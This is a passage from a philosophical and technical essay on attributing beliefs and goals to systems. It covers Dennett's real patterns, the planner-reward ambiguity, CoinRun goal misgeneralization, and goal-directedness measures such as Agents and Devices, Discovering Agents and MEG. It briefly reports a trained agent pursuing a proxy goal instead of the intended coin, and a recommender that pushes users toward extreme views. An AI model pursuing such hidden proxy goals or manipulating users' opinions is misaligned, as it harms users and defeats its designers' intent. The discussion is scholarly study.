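The ozone example doesn't fully support his argument. It shows that noise can contain a further pattern, which Dennett had already allowed for when he described Brown finding a regularity in what Jones ignored. It doesn't show that every component has a cause of its own. If a bathroom scale reads 70 kilos, we can write the reading as 100 minus 30, but nothing on the scale has to weigh 100 kilos.

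There is also a problem with treating arbitrary patterns as evidence. If you toss a coin 900 times and record the results as black and white dots, then by McAllister's account that pattern is present in frame A, with about 450 exceptions. But it is present in the same sense in every possible frame, so finding it doesn't help you tell which frame you have. McAllister's own principle is that a difference between structures must make a difference to their patterns, yet the coin-toss pattern is present however the frames differ.

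### Does prediction separate them?

McAllister could reply that the frames differ in how much noise comes with the pattern. That is true, but it is the observable difference he asked his opponents for. They also do not have to choose a threshold arbitrarily, because one follows from the mathematics: when black and white are equally likely, a pattern that gets half the dots wrong saves no bits in describing the frame.

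McAllister objects to projectibility as a test of which patterns are real, because a failed prediction never removes a pattern from the data. Suppose two patterns each fit one dataset with *n* percent noise, but only one fits the next dataset with the same amount of noise. The other is still in the new data with more noise, so McAllister thinks we have only corrected our estimate of its noise level. Favoring the successful pattern would make *n* percent the most noise a real pattern could have.

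We can test this on frame A, which is bar code with 25 percent noise, by comparing bar code with an exact copy of the frame. The copy fits frame A perfectly. But if Dennett's program prints another frame with fresh noise at the same level, bar code will be wrong about 25 percent of the dots and the copy about 37.5 percent. Someone who bets on the new dots at even odds, each time staking the share of his money that maximizes long-run growth, will gain about 14 percent per bet with bar code and 3 percent with the copy. If he stakes everything because the copy fit frame A perfectly, he will lose it all at the first wrong dot.

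The revised noise level does not depend on anyone's preferences, and it determines what anyone can do with the pattern. The copy does better than chance only because it contains bar code. For the new frame, someone who already has bar code gains nothing from the copy, so the copy is dispensable in Suñé and Martínez's sense.

McAllister adds that the order in which people discover patterns can't affect which ones are real. A final dataset containing every observation ever made would leave nothing to predict, yet all the patterns would still be in it. This is a fair point against defining reality by successful forecasts, but not against defining it by compression, which doesn't depend on order. Over a thousand frames like A, bar code saves about 170 bits per frame and the copy about 41, whichever frame comes first.

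McAllister objected to using compression as a test of which patterns are real, because the same pattern can compress the data best in one experiment but not in another. In his example, the experimenter changes the noise by replacing the other causes at work, until a different pattern compresses the second dataset best. Nothing causes that pattern, so the test picks the wrong one.

Suñé and Martínez's definition solves half of this problem, because a pattern needs to be indispensable for only one dataset, and the genuine pattern is indispensable in the original experiment. The other half assumes that the rival pattern is bogus. If the experimenter chose the new causes so that the data would follow the rival pattern, then those causes produced it, and it is as real as the bar code that Dennett's program printed. Chance could also produce the match, but rarely in a large dataset.

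McAllister's two rules are harder to satisfy in full. Ladyman and Ross break the rule against presupposing structures, because they rely on current physics to say which devices are possible. They accept this because they take the sciences as their starting point. Anyone who measures compression also has to choose a dataset and a reference machine. Petersen's comparison with velocity shows that the answer can still be objective, but only relative to those choices. McAllister's claim that Ladyman and Ross allow only one real pattern per dataset is less convincing. It holds for patterns that each reproduce all the data, but in the 1,200 MB example a great many partial patterns qualify as real.

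Ladyman also suggests telling patterns apart by checking whether independent methods find the same thing. Scientists came to accept atoms when unrelated experiments gave matching values for Avogadro's number, which fixes how many atoms there are in a given amount of a substance. They accepted tectonic plates, first proposed to explain rocks and fossils, after studying magnetism on the ocean floor. There is no reason to expect an arbitrary pattern subtracted from one dataset to appear in another. McAllister also rejects this test in earlier papers, but it is a fairly good reply to his example of changing the noise, because a real structure should keep appearing as the surrounding causes vary.

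### What each test implies for beliefs

Under the repaired version of Ladyman and Ross's definition, a belief is real if it helps predict what someone does and no simpler description does so equally well. A basic thermostat fails this test because "It switches the boiler on below 19 degrees" covers its behavior, and someone who knows this can't predict it any better by adding that the thermostat believes the room is too cold. Nobody has found a rule that simple for people. In the experiment with expert ratings, though, a brief rule predicted people's choices as well as Centaur did, so Centaur seems to be the dispensable pattern for those data.

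Ladyman's demand for independent evidence also suits beliefs better than it suits gliders, which show up in only one kind of data. If a woman thinks a bridge is unsafe, her belief may affect what she says about it, which route she drives and whether she lets her children cross.

Millhouse's test is less favorable to beliefs, because they count as less real if the dictionary connecting movements with actions is longer. The variety of movements that Dennett cited against the Martians makes that dictionary longer. Until someone estimates its length, we can't use the test to judge how real beliefs are compared with, for example, the contents of a computer's memory.

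Wallace argues that people do have beliefs, and that beliefs are no less real than fluids or atoms. His condition is that we should be able to understand how mechanisms in the brain make the intentional description work. Physicists have largely achieved this kind of understanding for fluids, and in many cases they have calculated properties such as viscosity from the atoms and matched the measurements. For thought, Wallace says, we have at most suggestive fragments. He also calls his remarks outside physics tentative, so the comparison gives some support to the reality of beliefs, but the case for fluids remains stronger.

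If McAllister is right, beliefs are real, but so are the patterns that astrologers see and the lectern's desire to stay where it is. Churchland could agree that beliefs are real in this sense and still expect neuroscience to replace them.

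## When several sets of beliefs and goals fit the same behavior

Two interpretations of the same person can both predict well and still disagree about something important. Dennett illustrates this with Brown and Jones, who earlier bet on different patterns in the same noisy dots and now interpret a woman called Ella. Each attributes a set of beliefs and desires to her and bets on what she will do. Their interpretations are broadly alike, but they treat different parts of her behavior as noise. In the most serious case, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't.

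Dennett considered how Brown's and Jones's bets might turn out over time. When they agree, they are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and both attribute the errors to noise. When they disagree, sometimes Brown wins, sometimes Jones wins, and sometimes both lose. There may be no pattern in these wins that either could use to improve his interpretation. If so, Dennett held, both have found real patterns, and no deeper fact makes one interpretation the true account of what Ella believes and wants.

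If Ella does kill herself, Jones can count his mistake as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. In her last seconds the evidence would come to strongly favor Brown. But most failed predictions are preceded by last-minute warning signs, and both men had chosen to ignore such details to make prediction practical. To use those signs earlier, they would have had to move down to the design or physical stance.

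Dennett thought that some interpretations can be refuted. Jones might insist that Ella never meant to die, claim that she thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, and then need a further reason to explain why she had that fantasy. An interpretation that needs more and more of these excuses is wrong.

Suppose Brown and Jones each make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. They agree on 900, of which 855 are right, and each is right on half of the other 100. They then tie at 905 correct predictions, and recording the exceptions to either interpretation takes about 453 bits. Someone with both interpretations can treat the disputed predictions as coin tosses, and needs only about 358 bits to record their outcomes and the exceptions to the shared predictions. Each interpretation therefore carries information that the other lacks, so neither makes the other dispensable in Suñé and Martínez's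 sense. But this record gives no reason to trust Brown over Jones about Ella's suicide.

Ella is imaginary, and Dennett gave no example of a real person whose behavior two interpretations continue to fit equally well. He accepted that one interpretation may often come to fit better as evidence comes in, and denied only that this must always happen.

### Translation manuals and temperature scales

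Dennett was extending Quine's thesis that translation is indeterminate. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language from what its speakers say and when they say it. If they say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears, the word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", as long as the linguist adjusts the translation of other words to match. Two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still differ. Quine held that no fact would then make one of them correct.

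Quine claimed that in translation there may be nothing left to find out. This differs from a lack of evidence, as in an unsolved murder, where somebody is guilty even if detectives never learn who. *Measuring the Mental* also argues that the indeterminacy of meaning is not just a case of data failing to decide between theories, and traces much of it to indeterminacy about what is rational.

Davidson accepted Quine's thesis but thought it was almost trivial. He compared rival interpretations to temperature scales. Air at 0 degrees Celsius is also at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and having two numbers for it doesn't make temperature unreal. Similarly, one person might have several equally good ways of using their own sentences to describe another's thoughts.

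Part of a thermometer reading depends on the scale. The number for 20 degrees Celsius is twice the number for 10, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50. Other comparisons hold on both scales. For example, if the temperature rose twice as much in the afternoon as in the morning, it did so in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Linguistic Practice and Its Discontents* (George, 2004) quotes Davidson as saying that once Quine had weaned us from "the myth of meanings", we could ask what is invariant. Introducing the essays collected in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, Davidson (2001) wrote that one of them aimed to put to rest doubts about whether there are facts about what people believe and want. He also denied that accepting Quine's thesis means giving up people's special authority about their own minds.

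Dennett thought the comparison with temperature was flawed. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings always lead to the same prediction about whether a pond will freeze, and a simple formula converts one into the other. Brown's interpretation can't be converted into Jones's this way, because Brown and Jones would bet differently on whether Ella will live.

Davidson could have answered that Ella's case isn't an example of Quine's thesis. Quine's translation manuals fit all of a speaker's dispositions, while Brown and Jones both get some of Ella's behavior wrong. A third interpretation might predict her behavior better than either and replace them both. Dennett's argument requires that no interpretation in terms of beliefs and desires can do this, so that only details of her brain or body could improve the predictions.

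An older example of Dennett's is closer to Quine's. Two people agree about everything a machine will do, but they describe it as different Turing machines. Both people think it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are errors. Dennett thought the question of which Turing machine it really is has no answer.

### Rorty and the sea chart

According to Dennett, the philosopher Richard Rorty held that the pattern exists only in the eyes of the interpreters. If so, interpreters might seem to predict one another successfully only because everyone who interprets behavior this way supports everyone else's belief that it works.

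Dennett replied that we sometimes explain a description's success by its accuracy. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date sea chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart shows where the rocks are. Folk psychology likewise does better than astrology. If folk psychology's success were only mutual encouragement, Rorty would have to explain how it differs from astrology, which has a smaller following but an equally elaborate system of patterns. Dennett's answer was that people can win bets with folk psychology but not with astrology.

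Rorty (2010), in *Daniel Dennett on Intrinsicality*, asked when an explanation has to mention a thing and when it need only explain why people think the thing exists. The Copernicans thought they had only to explain why people believed the sun moved. Dennett's reply is that someone who explains why people talk about beliefs still has to explain why such talk helps them predict a car's arrival. This reply is strongest for outcomes like a car's arrival, which anyone can check without interpreting anybody. It is weaker when the prediction is about whether Ella will take offense, since the people who judge whether she did are using folk psychology too.

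In *Back from the Drawing Board*, a later reply to critics, Dennett (1993) agreed with Rorty that there is no neutral standpoint from which to certify the standards of science. But he did not draw Rorty's more radical conclusions, and was content to rely on the ordinary scientific picture of the world. His argument against Rorty therefore assumes that winning bets is evidence of accuracy. Astrologers could reject this assumption only by giving up a standard they use everywhere else.

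### Finding a goal for any system

Brown and Jones know only part of what Ella would do. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025), McGregor, timorl and Virgo asked which interpretations are possible when the interpreter knows exactly how a system would behave in every situation. They describe the system by its policy, a rule giving the probability of each action after any history of sensor readings and actions.

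The interpreter pairs the policy with an imagined environment, which receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step the environment may also give a success signal, which the system can't detect. The system's supposed goal is to maximize the probability that success occurs at least once. If no policy would do better in the imagined environment, the interpreter may say that the system believes it is in that environment and wants success. The imagined environment doesn't have to resemble the real one.

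Every system has at least one interpretation of this kind. When success is impossible, every policy has zero chance of success, so all policies are equally good and therefore optimal. A rock's behavior is thus consistent with that of a rational agent that believes it cannot succeed.

A more informative interpretation would make the system's policy the only optimal one. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that such an interpretation exists if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing after the same history. A policy that involves chance can't be the only optimal one, because its probability of success is an average over the choices it might make. If turning left succeeds 60 percent of the time and turning right 40 percent, tossing a coin succeeds 50 percent of the time, so always turning left is better. If both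 succeed equally often, always turning left is just as good as tossing the coin.

For a deterministic system, the proof uses an environment in which the system can't succeed after it departs from its policy. Suppose the chance of success is one-half at each step up to and including the first departure, and zero afterward. A system that never departs will eventually succeed with probability 1, while one that first departs at the third step has only a 7/8 chance. The environment must also send random sensor readings so that it tests the system in every possible situation.

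Dennett's lectern can be interpreted in this way, as staying still because it believes that moving would ruin everything. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such an explanation would rarely if ever be useful for a real agent. They acknowledge that their framework can't determine which attributions are better, or for which systems the intentional stance is more useful than the physical stance. So we learn almost nothing about a system from the fact that its behavior is optimal for some goal, and any score for goal-directedness needs a standard beyond optimality.

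### Keeping the beliefs up to date

An interpretation should also explain how a system's beliefs change with experience. McGregor and colleagues proved that if an interpretation fits now, an updated version of it will fit after the next step. The update nearly follows Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. The interpreter takes account of the latest action and sensor reading, but also has to assume that success has not yet occurred.

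Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of having already succeeded but can't tell whether it has. If it has, action A will bring a second success. If it hasn't, only action B will bring a first one. Action A is more likely to produce a success now, but a second success is worth nothing, so the agent should choose B and act as if it had not yet succeeded. Alternatively, the interpreter can imagine an environment in which success can happen only once, and then the ordinary Bayesian update is enough.

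These results don't always hold for agents with limited memory. Suppose a driver needs the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. His only best policy is to turn off at random, with probability one-half at each exit, which gives him a one-in-four chance of success. McGregor and colleagues showed that no beliefs we could attribute to such a driver would update in the nearly Bayesian way.

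### Splitting behavior into a planner and a reward

McGregor and colleagues assumed that the system acts as well as it can, given its beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer what people want from what they do. They represented a person's goals by a reward R, which gives a number to each action in each situation. A planner *p* turns the reward into behavior, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward together explain a policy π if

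*p*(R) = π

Any reward at all can explain any policy, because the planner may ignore the reward and produce π regardless.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker player, Alice, who has to call or fold. She has a strong hand and the odds favor her, but her opponent Bob has been playing very confidently. She may want money, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win. If she calls, the winner gains $100 from the loser, and folding counts as zero. In the example, Alice calls.

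| What Alice wants | Her estimate of her chance of winning | Average value to her of calling | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win money | 90% | +80 | Takes the better option |
| Bob to win money | 10% | +80 | Takes the better option |
| Bob to win money | 90% | −80 | Takes the worse option |
| Nothing | Any | 0 | Calls regardless |

More observations can rule out some of these explanations. If Alice knew Bob's cards and saw that she would lose, she would fold if she wanted money and call if she wanted him to win. But nothing she does can separate the first row from the third. If −*p* is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

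(−*p*)(−R) = *p*(R)

A perfect minimizer of the opposite reward therefore does the same thing as a perfect maximizer of the original reward in every possible situation, observed or not. A program designed to help Alice on the assumption that the third row is true would help her lose her money.

Simplicity doesn't settle which set of beliefs and goals is right, because reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few bits to a description. Under Suñé and Martínez's test, the shorter version would make the longer one dispensable, but which is shorter could depend on the reference machine used to measure length. So compression can show that Alice's play has a pattern without showing whether she is trying to win or lose.

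Some absurd explanations may even be simpler than the sensible one. One such explanation gives Alice a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, which implies that she wanted to make every blunder she made. Any planner and reward that explain π can be used to generate it, so they can't be much simpler than π. A short program can build the absurd explanations from π, so they are nearly as simple as any explanation can be.

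A sensible explanation has to add information about which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation has to treat this as a bias and specify how strong it is for chocolate and for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones. They also argue that counting running time as well as length would not remove the problem.

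### The coin and the end of the level

Two goals often fit the same behavior only because nobody has observed the system in a situation where they would lead it to act differently. In a well-known experiment, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and only reaching it earned a reward. "Get the coin" and "go to the end of the level" therefore predicted the same behavior and fitted the rewards equally well.

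The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. "Get the coin" had been a poor description of its goal all along, but the training levels could not have shown this.

At least two goals still fitted the behavior, since the agent might have been trying to reach the wall or simply to move right. The researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached it, which favored "move right". But the agent also had a part called a critic, whose estimates of future reward were highest just before the wall. So the part that chose the moves and the part that evaluated them fitted different goals.

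When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to pursue it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with a different learning algorithm also learned to go for the coin, after practicing on the changed levels without any information about rewards. The agent could learn from those levels that the coin and the end of the level were separate, but not which one was rewarded, so its preference for the coin had to come from the algorithm's design or the agent's earlier training.

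Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so color had mattered more than shape. Before the test, its success at finding yellow lines fit both a goal of reaching yellow objects and a goal of reaching lines. Each of these networks learned only one simple game, but similar questions arise about a language model's goals.

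Even moving the coin doesn't separate goals from beliefs. An agent that wanted the coin but believed it was always further to the right would also run past the one on the screen. We reject this explanation because we assume an agent that can see a coin will believe it is there.

### What narrows the choice

Dennett's rules for attributing beliefs and desires contain assumptions like this one. One rule is that a system believes the relevant truths available to it, which excludes the convinced coin-seeker and most of the imagined environments in which one wrong move is disastrous. Armstrong and Mindermann call such principles normative assumptions and argue that behavior alone can't establish them. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions.

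Looking inside the system may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two programs that could be playing Alice's hand. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one-half. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one-half. Reading the code would suggest whether Alice wants money or Bob, but only if variables with names like "chance of winning" stand for what their names suggest.

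Dennett's appeal to evolution to defend the assumption of rationality doesn't rule out the perfect minimizer. Natural selection acts on what animals do, and an animal with reversed desires and a reversed planner would behave the same as a normal animal and survive equally well. An interpretationist can give a better answer by arguing that wanting something largely consists in tending to choose what leads to it. On that view, the perfect minimizer of one reward is an oddly described maximizer of the opposite reward. Davidson's comparison with temperature scales fits this case because the two descriptions always give the same predictions.

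Ordinary irrationality is harder to deal with. Stich's chocolate eater knows that the bar will give him a week of hives and eats it anyway. If we assume he is perfectly rational, he wanted the chocolate more than he minded the hives, but if we allow for weakness of will, he made a mistake. He may throw away the rest of the chocolate and say the next day that he regrets eating it, but this shows that he made a mistake only if his calmer judgments are a better guide to what he wants than his choice in the shop. People disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. People with different standards can agree about everything the man does and still disagree about what he wanted.

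## Measuring whether a system is better predicted as an agent

Once an observer has decided what mistakes to expect from people, working out what someone wants becomes a calculation. Inverse planning treats the person as a planner and works back from actions to goals, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and P(actions | goal) is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) proposed this as an account of how people understand one another.

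The planner has to make occasional mistakes, because otherwise a single wrong step would rule out a goal. A common choice is to make the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × value), where value is the action's expected benefit minus a penalty for taking it. When β is zero, the planner acts at random, and when β is very large, it almost always takes the best action. At β = 2.5, it is about 12 times as likely to take an action as one whose value is one unit lower.

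### How closely people's attributions fit the model

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested such a model with animations of a student looking for lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck share two parking spots, so at least one is always missing. In one animation, the student sees the Korean truck, walks past it to look behind a building, finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he likes Mexican food best and expected to find the Mexican truck, which never appears. The model attributes the same preference and expectation to him, because they make the detour worthwhile.

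Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and his initial beliefs in 73 animations. The researchers compared the average ratings with the output of the full model and of three simpler ones. A correlation of 1 in the table would mean a perfect match.

| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
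| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Cues from the student's movement, with no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The movement cues did almost as well as the full model on beliefs, though their predictions mostly fell into two clusters. The cues did much worse in a second experiment, where participants couldn't see the food carts and had to infer from the student's path which cart was where. The full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with participants' answers, compared with 0.61 for the cues.

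These results describe how people attribute beliefs and desires, but can't show that the attributions are true. The student was a triangle on a screen and had no beliefs. Baker and colleagues also excluded five of their original 78 animations because the paths made no sense for a rational agent. To find out whether treating something as an agent helps predict it, we have to compare that approach with other ways of predicting the same behavior.

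### A walker takes ten steps

Suppose a walker takes ten steps across a hall of 100 square cells, arranged in five rows of twenty. Each step can go in any of four directions, so recording the path takes two bits per step, or 20 bits in total. A model that gives a probability of 0.9 to each step the walker actually takes reduces the record to about 0.15 bits per step, which saves about 18.5 bits over the whole path.

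As in any two-part code, the total length includes the bits needed to state the model. Naming one of the 100 cells as the walker's goal takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The mechanical rule "go east" takes 2 bits, because it picks one direction out of four. If the walker goes straight east to the goal, both models predict every step equally well, so the total is about 4.6 bits shorter with the rule.

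Now suppose walls leave only one shortest path to the goal, and this path includes a step north. We would expect someone heading for the goal to take that step. The rule gave it a chance of one in thirty, because it divided its remaining probability of 0.1 equally among three directions, so recording the step takes 4.9 bits instead of 0.15.

| Ten-step path | Total bits using "go east" | Total bits using the goal |
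|---|---|---|
| Straight east | 3.5 | 8.2 |
| One step north to pass a wall | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| One step north and one step back south | 13.0 | 8.2 |

Predicting the walk from the goal takes slightly fewer bits after one sidestep and clearly fewer after two. But this comparison assumes that the observer already has the map and a way to find shortest paths. Sending a map that marks each of 100 cells as wall or floor could take 100 bits, far more than one walk can save, so sending it is worthwhile only if the observer can use the map again.

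The comparison also depends on which rules we allow. "Go east, and step north when blocked" names two directions, so it might take 4 bits, and it would describe the path with one sidestep in fewer bits than the goal does. The goal is more likely to give the shorter description over several walks. If the walker starts from different sides of the hall and always ends in the same cell, each walk may need a new rule, but the observer has to name the goal only once.

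### Comparing agents with devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this kind of comparison into a general method. It describes a device by how its outputs respond to its inputs, and an agent by what it tries to maximize. Some systems are much easier to describe one way than the other. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but it can be described briefly as wanting to win at Go.

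The observer supplies a record of the system's inputs and outputs, a set of device models and a set of agent models. Each set gives the recorded behavior an average probability, weighted by how plausible each model seemed beforehand. If agents and devices start out equally likely, then

P(agent | behavior) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where M_agent and M_device are those two averages.

To test the method, the researchers steered a triangle around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. In the device model, each move depends only on the triangle's last move and what is directly in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations and about 3 × 10¹⁴ possible rules. In the agent model, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of random mistakes. The table converts the results to bits, and the description with fewer bits is better.

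| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | 93 | 44 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

A difference of ten bits makes one description about a thousand times as probable as the other, so most of these classifications are clear. The triangle that took a roundabout route to the blue balloon still counted as an agent. Orseau and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of reaching that balloon.

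The triangle that changed balloons counts as an agent only because the researchers allowed its goal to change. With a fixed goal, the agent description took 133 bits, more than the device description. For the random path, the method gave a 92 percent probability that the triangle was a device, yet guessing every move would have taken 200 bits, fewer than either description. The method has no category for behavior that neither set of models predicts, so a high probability of being a device doesn't mean that the device models predict the behavior well.

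The result also depends on which goals the agent models include. A person might say that the wall-following triangle wanted to avoid walls, but the agent models included only balloons as goals, so the experiment never compared wall avoidance with the mechanical rule. The agent models also used a solved map of the grid that didn't count against them, while the device models used information from only one cell ahead.

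Allowing every possible model does not easily make the comparison fair. If the devices include all computer programs, weighted by length, some of those programs are planners with goals built in, so the agent description can win by at most about the length of a planner. Orseau and colleagues considered penalizing programs that run slowly, but then everything may look like an agent, because the penalty does not count the time agent models spend planning. They suggested offsetting this advantage by doubling the penalty on the length of the goal. The result could then depend on how large a penalty the observer picks.

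### Changing what the actions do

A record of behavior can also make an accident look like a purpose. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is in the best position to stop the water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world in a different way.

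They illustrate this with a mouse that starts in the middle of three icy squares. It can go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent, and going left gets it 30 percent of the time. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is on the left 90 percent of the time, these chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left. It also changes direction if it starts slipping most of the time.

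A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goals from its means of achieving them. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. If it still responded, its position would count as something it valued for its own sake.

The method starts from a list of variables and the results of changing how each one works. It produces a diagram showing which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which decisions belong to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues proved that the diagram is correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that experimenters can change how each variable works in any way. They worked through examples on paper and ran no experiments on real systems.

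One of those examples is a content recommender that can earn more clicks by making people's views more extreme. To prevent this, designers might reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. But if they built that model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model's predictions, and so what the recommender learns to recommend. By the intervention test, the recommender may therefore still be steering people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

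Machines that have stopped learning can fail the test. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. By this test, the thermostat isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently for such a heater. Likewise, a trained network usually fails the test, while the training process passes. The network that ran past the coin in CoinRun would therefore not count as an agent, even though we can predict its moves well by assuming it is trying to get to the right. Dennett's test depends on how well we can predict the finished system, so the two tests can give different results for the same machine.

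*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on this definition but distinguishes degrees of adaptation. A thermostat's responses are fixed, a self-driving car adapts to its surroundings, and a robotic gripper changes its way of grasping after successes and failures.

The diagram also depends on how the observer divides the system into variables. If the observer leaves out a goal, the method instead labels the variables that directly affect that goal as goals. When a person and a robot share a goal, the method treats them as a single agent. In an actor-critic system, a common design for learning programs, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward they will bring. A detailed diagram shows the actor trying to get high marks from the critic and the critic trying to predict accurately, so neither is trying to get the reward. A diagram with fewer variables shows one agent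 trying to get the reward.

Kenton and colleagues called both diagrams accurate but gave no general account of when such a simplification is allowed. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) supplied one in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. In their account, a group counts as a single agent if a simpler causal model, in which the group pursues one goal, correctly represents the detailed model of its members. They call an agent non-trivial only if its behavior differs between at least two situations, to rule out goals that any behavior would satisfy.

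### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues wanted a measure that came in degrees and that researchers could compute. They also objected that the intervention test depends on which variables someone has labeled as mechanisms, the parts that control how other variables behave. The same mouse counts as an agent in a diagram with these labels but not in an equivalent diagram without them.

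Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the improvement over random guessing that an observer gets by assuming that a system pursues a particular goal. For each level of success, the observer considers the most random policy that achieves it, and so assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and how well it does. If the system can see everything relevant about its current state, these policies are the noisy planners of inverse planning, each with its own β. The score for a policy π is

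MEG(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ (log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log (1/*n*)) ]

Here *d* is the action the system takes in situation *s*, *n* is the number of actions available, and π_β is the noisy planner. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π. The observer chooses the β that makes the predictions most accurate.

Suppose a mouse finds cheese on its left or right, equally often, and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best noisy planner also goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, and the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is −0.50. Guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms; in bits, the score is about 0.28. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, or one bit, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

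Doubling all the values in a goal doesn't change MEG, because a smaller β cancels the effect. MEG is zero for any goal the system can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets the maximum score, because β can be negative. This is another example of the planner-reward ambiguity, and the researchers note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

When the goal is unknown, the observer can search a set of candidate goals for the one with the highest score. The set has to be limited, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues limit it by choosing which variables the goal may mention, such as the mouse's location but not its movements. They mention that one could instead penalize complicated goals, much as 6.6 bits were counted against the walker's goal.

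MEG has no such penalty, and it compares the goal's predictions only with guessing. The walker who went straight east could therefore get a high score for trying to reach a cell, even though "go east" was the shorter explanation. A high score shows that a goal predicts the behavior, but not that it does so better than a mechanical rule would.

The researchers tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The player starts in one top corner and must reach the other without stepping on the cliff squares between them, while a wind sometimes blows it toward the cliff. They scored several policies twice, first with the game's actual reward and then with the best goal a neural network could find.

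| Policy | Score using the actual reward | Score using the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, with one goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, with goal squares extending four cells from the corner | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Optimal except for a 10 percent chance of a random move | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Optimal except for a 50 percent chance of a random move | 0.2 | 2.9 |

Adding goal squares roughly halved the score for the actual reward because it made the task easier. Many policies do well on an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the player was trying. The score for the best goal found stayed high because the player always went to the nearest goal squares, and the search found a goal that included only those. In the top row, the goal the search found scored lower than the actual reward. Such a search can miss the best goal, so its score is only a lower bound on the best goal's score.

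The third row is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to discover a system's real goal this way. The policy pursued the game's reward nine times out of ten, but the goal found by the search predicted its moves far better than that reward did. This is probably because a noisy planner rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, while this policy's random moves were as likely to take it over the cliff as anywhere else. If so, the score fell from about 38 to 2.4 because the observer was wrong about the system's errors, even though it had the right goal.

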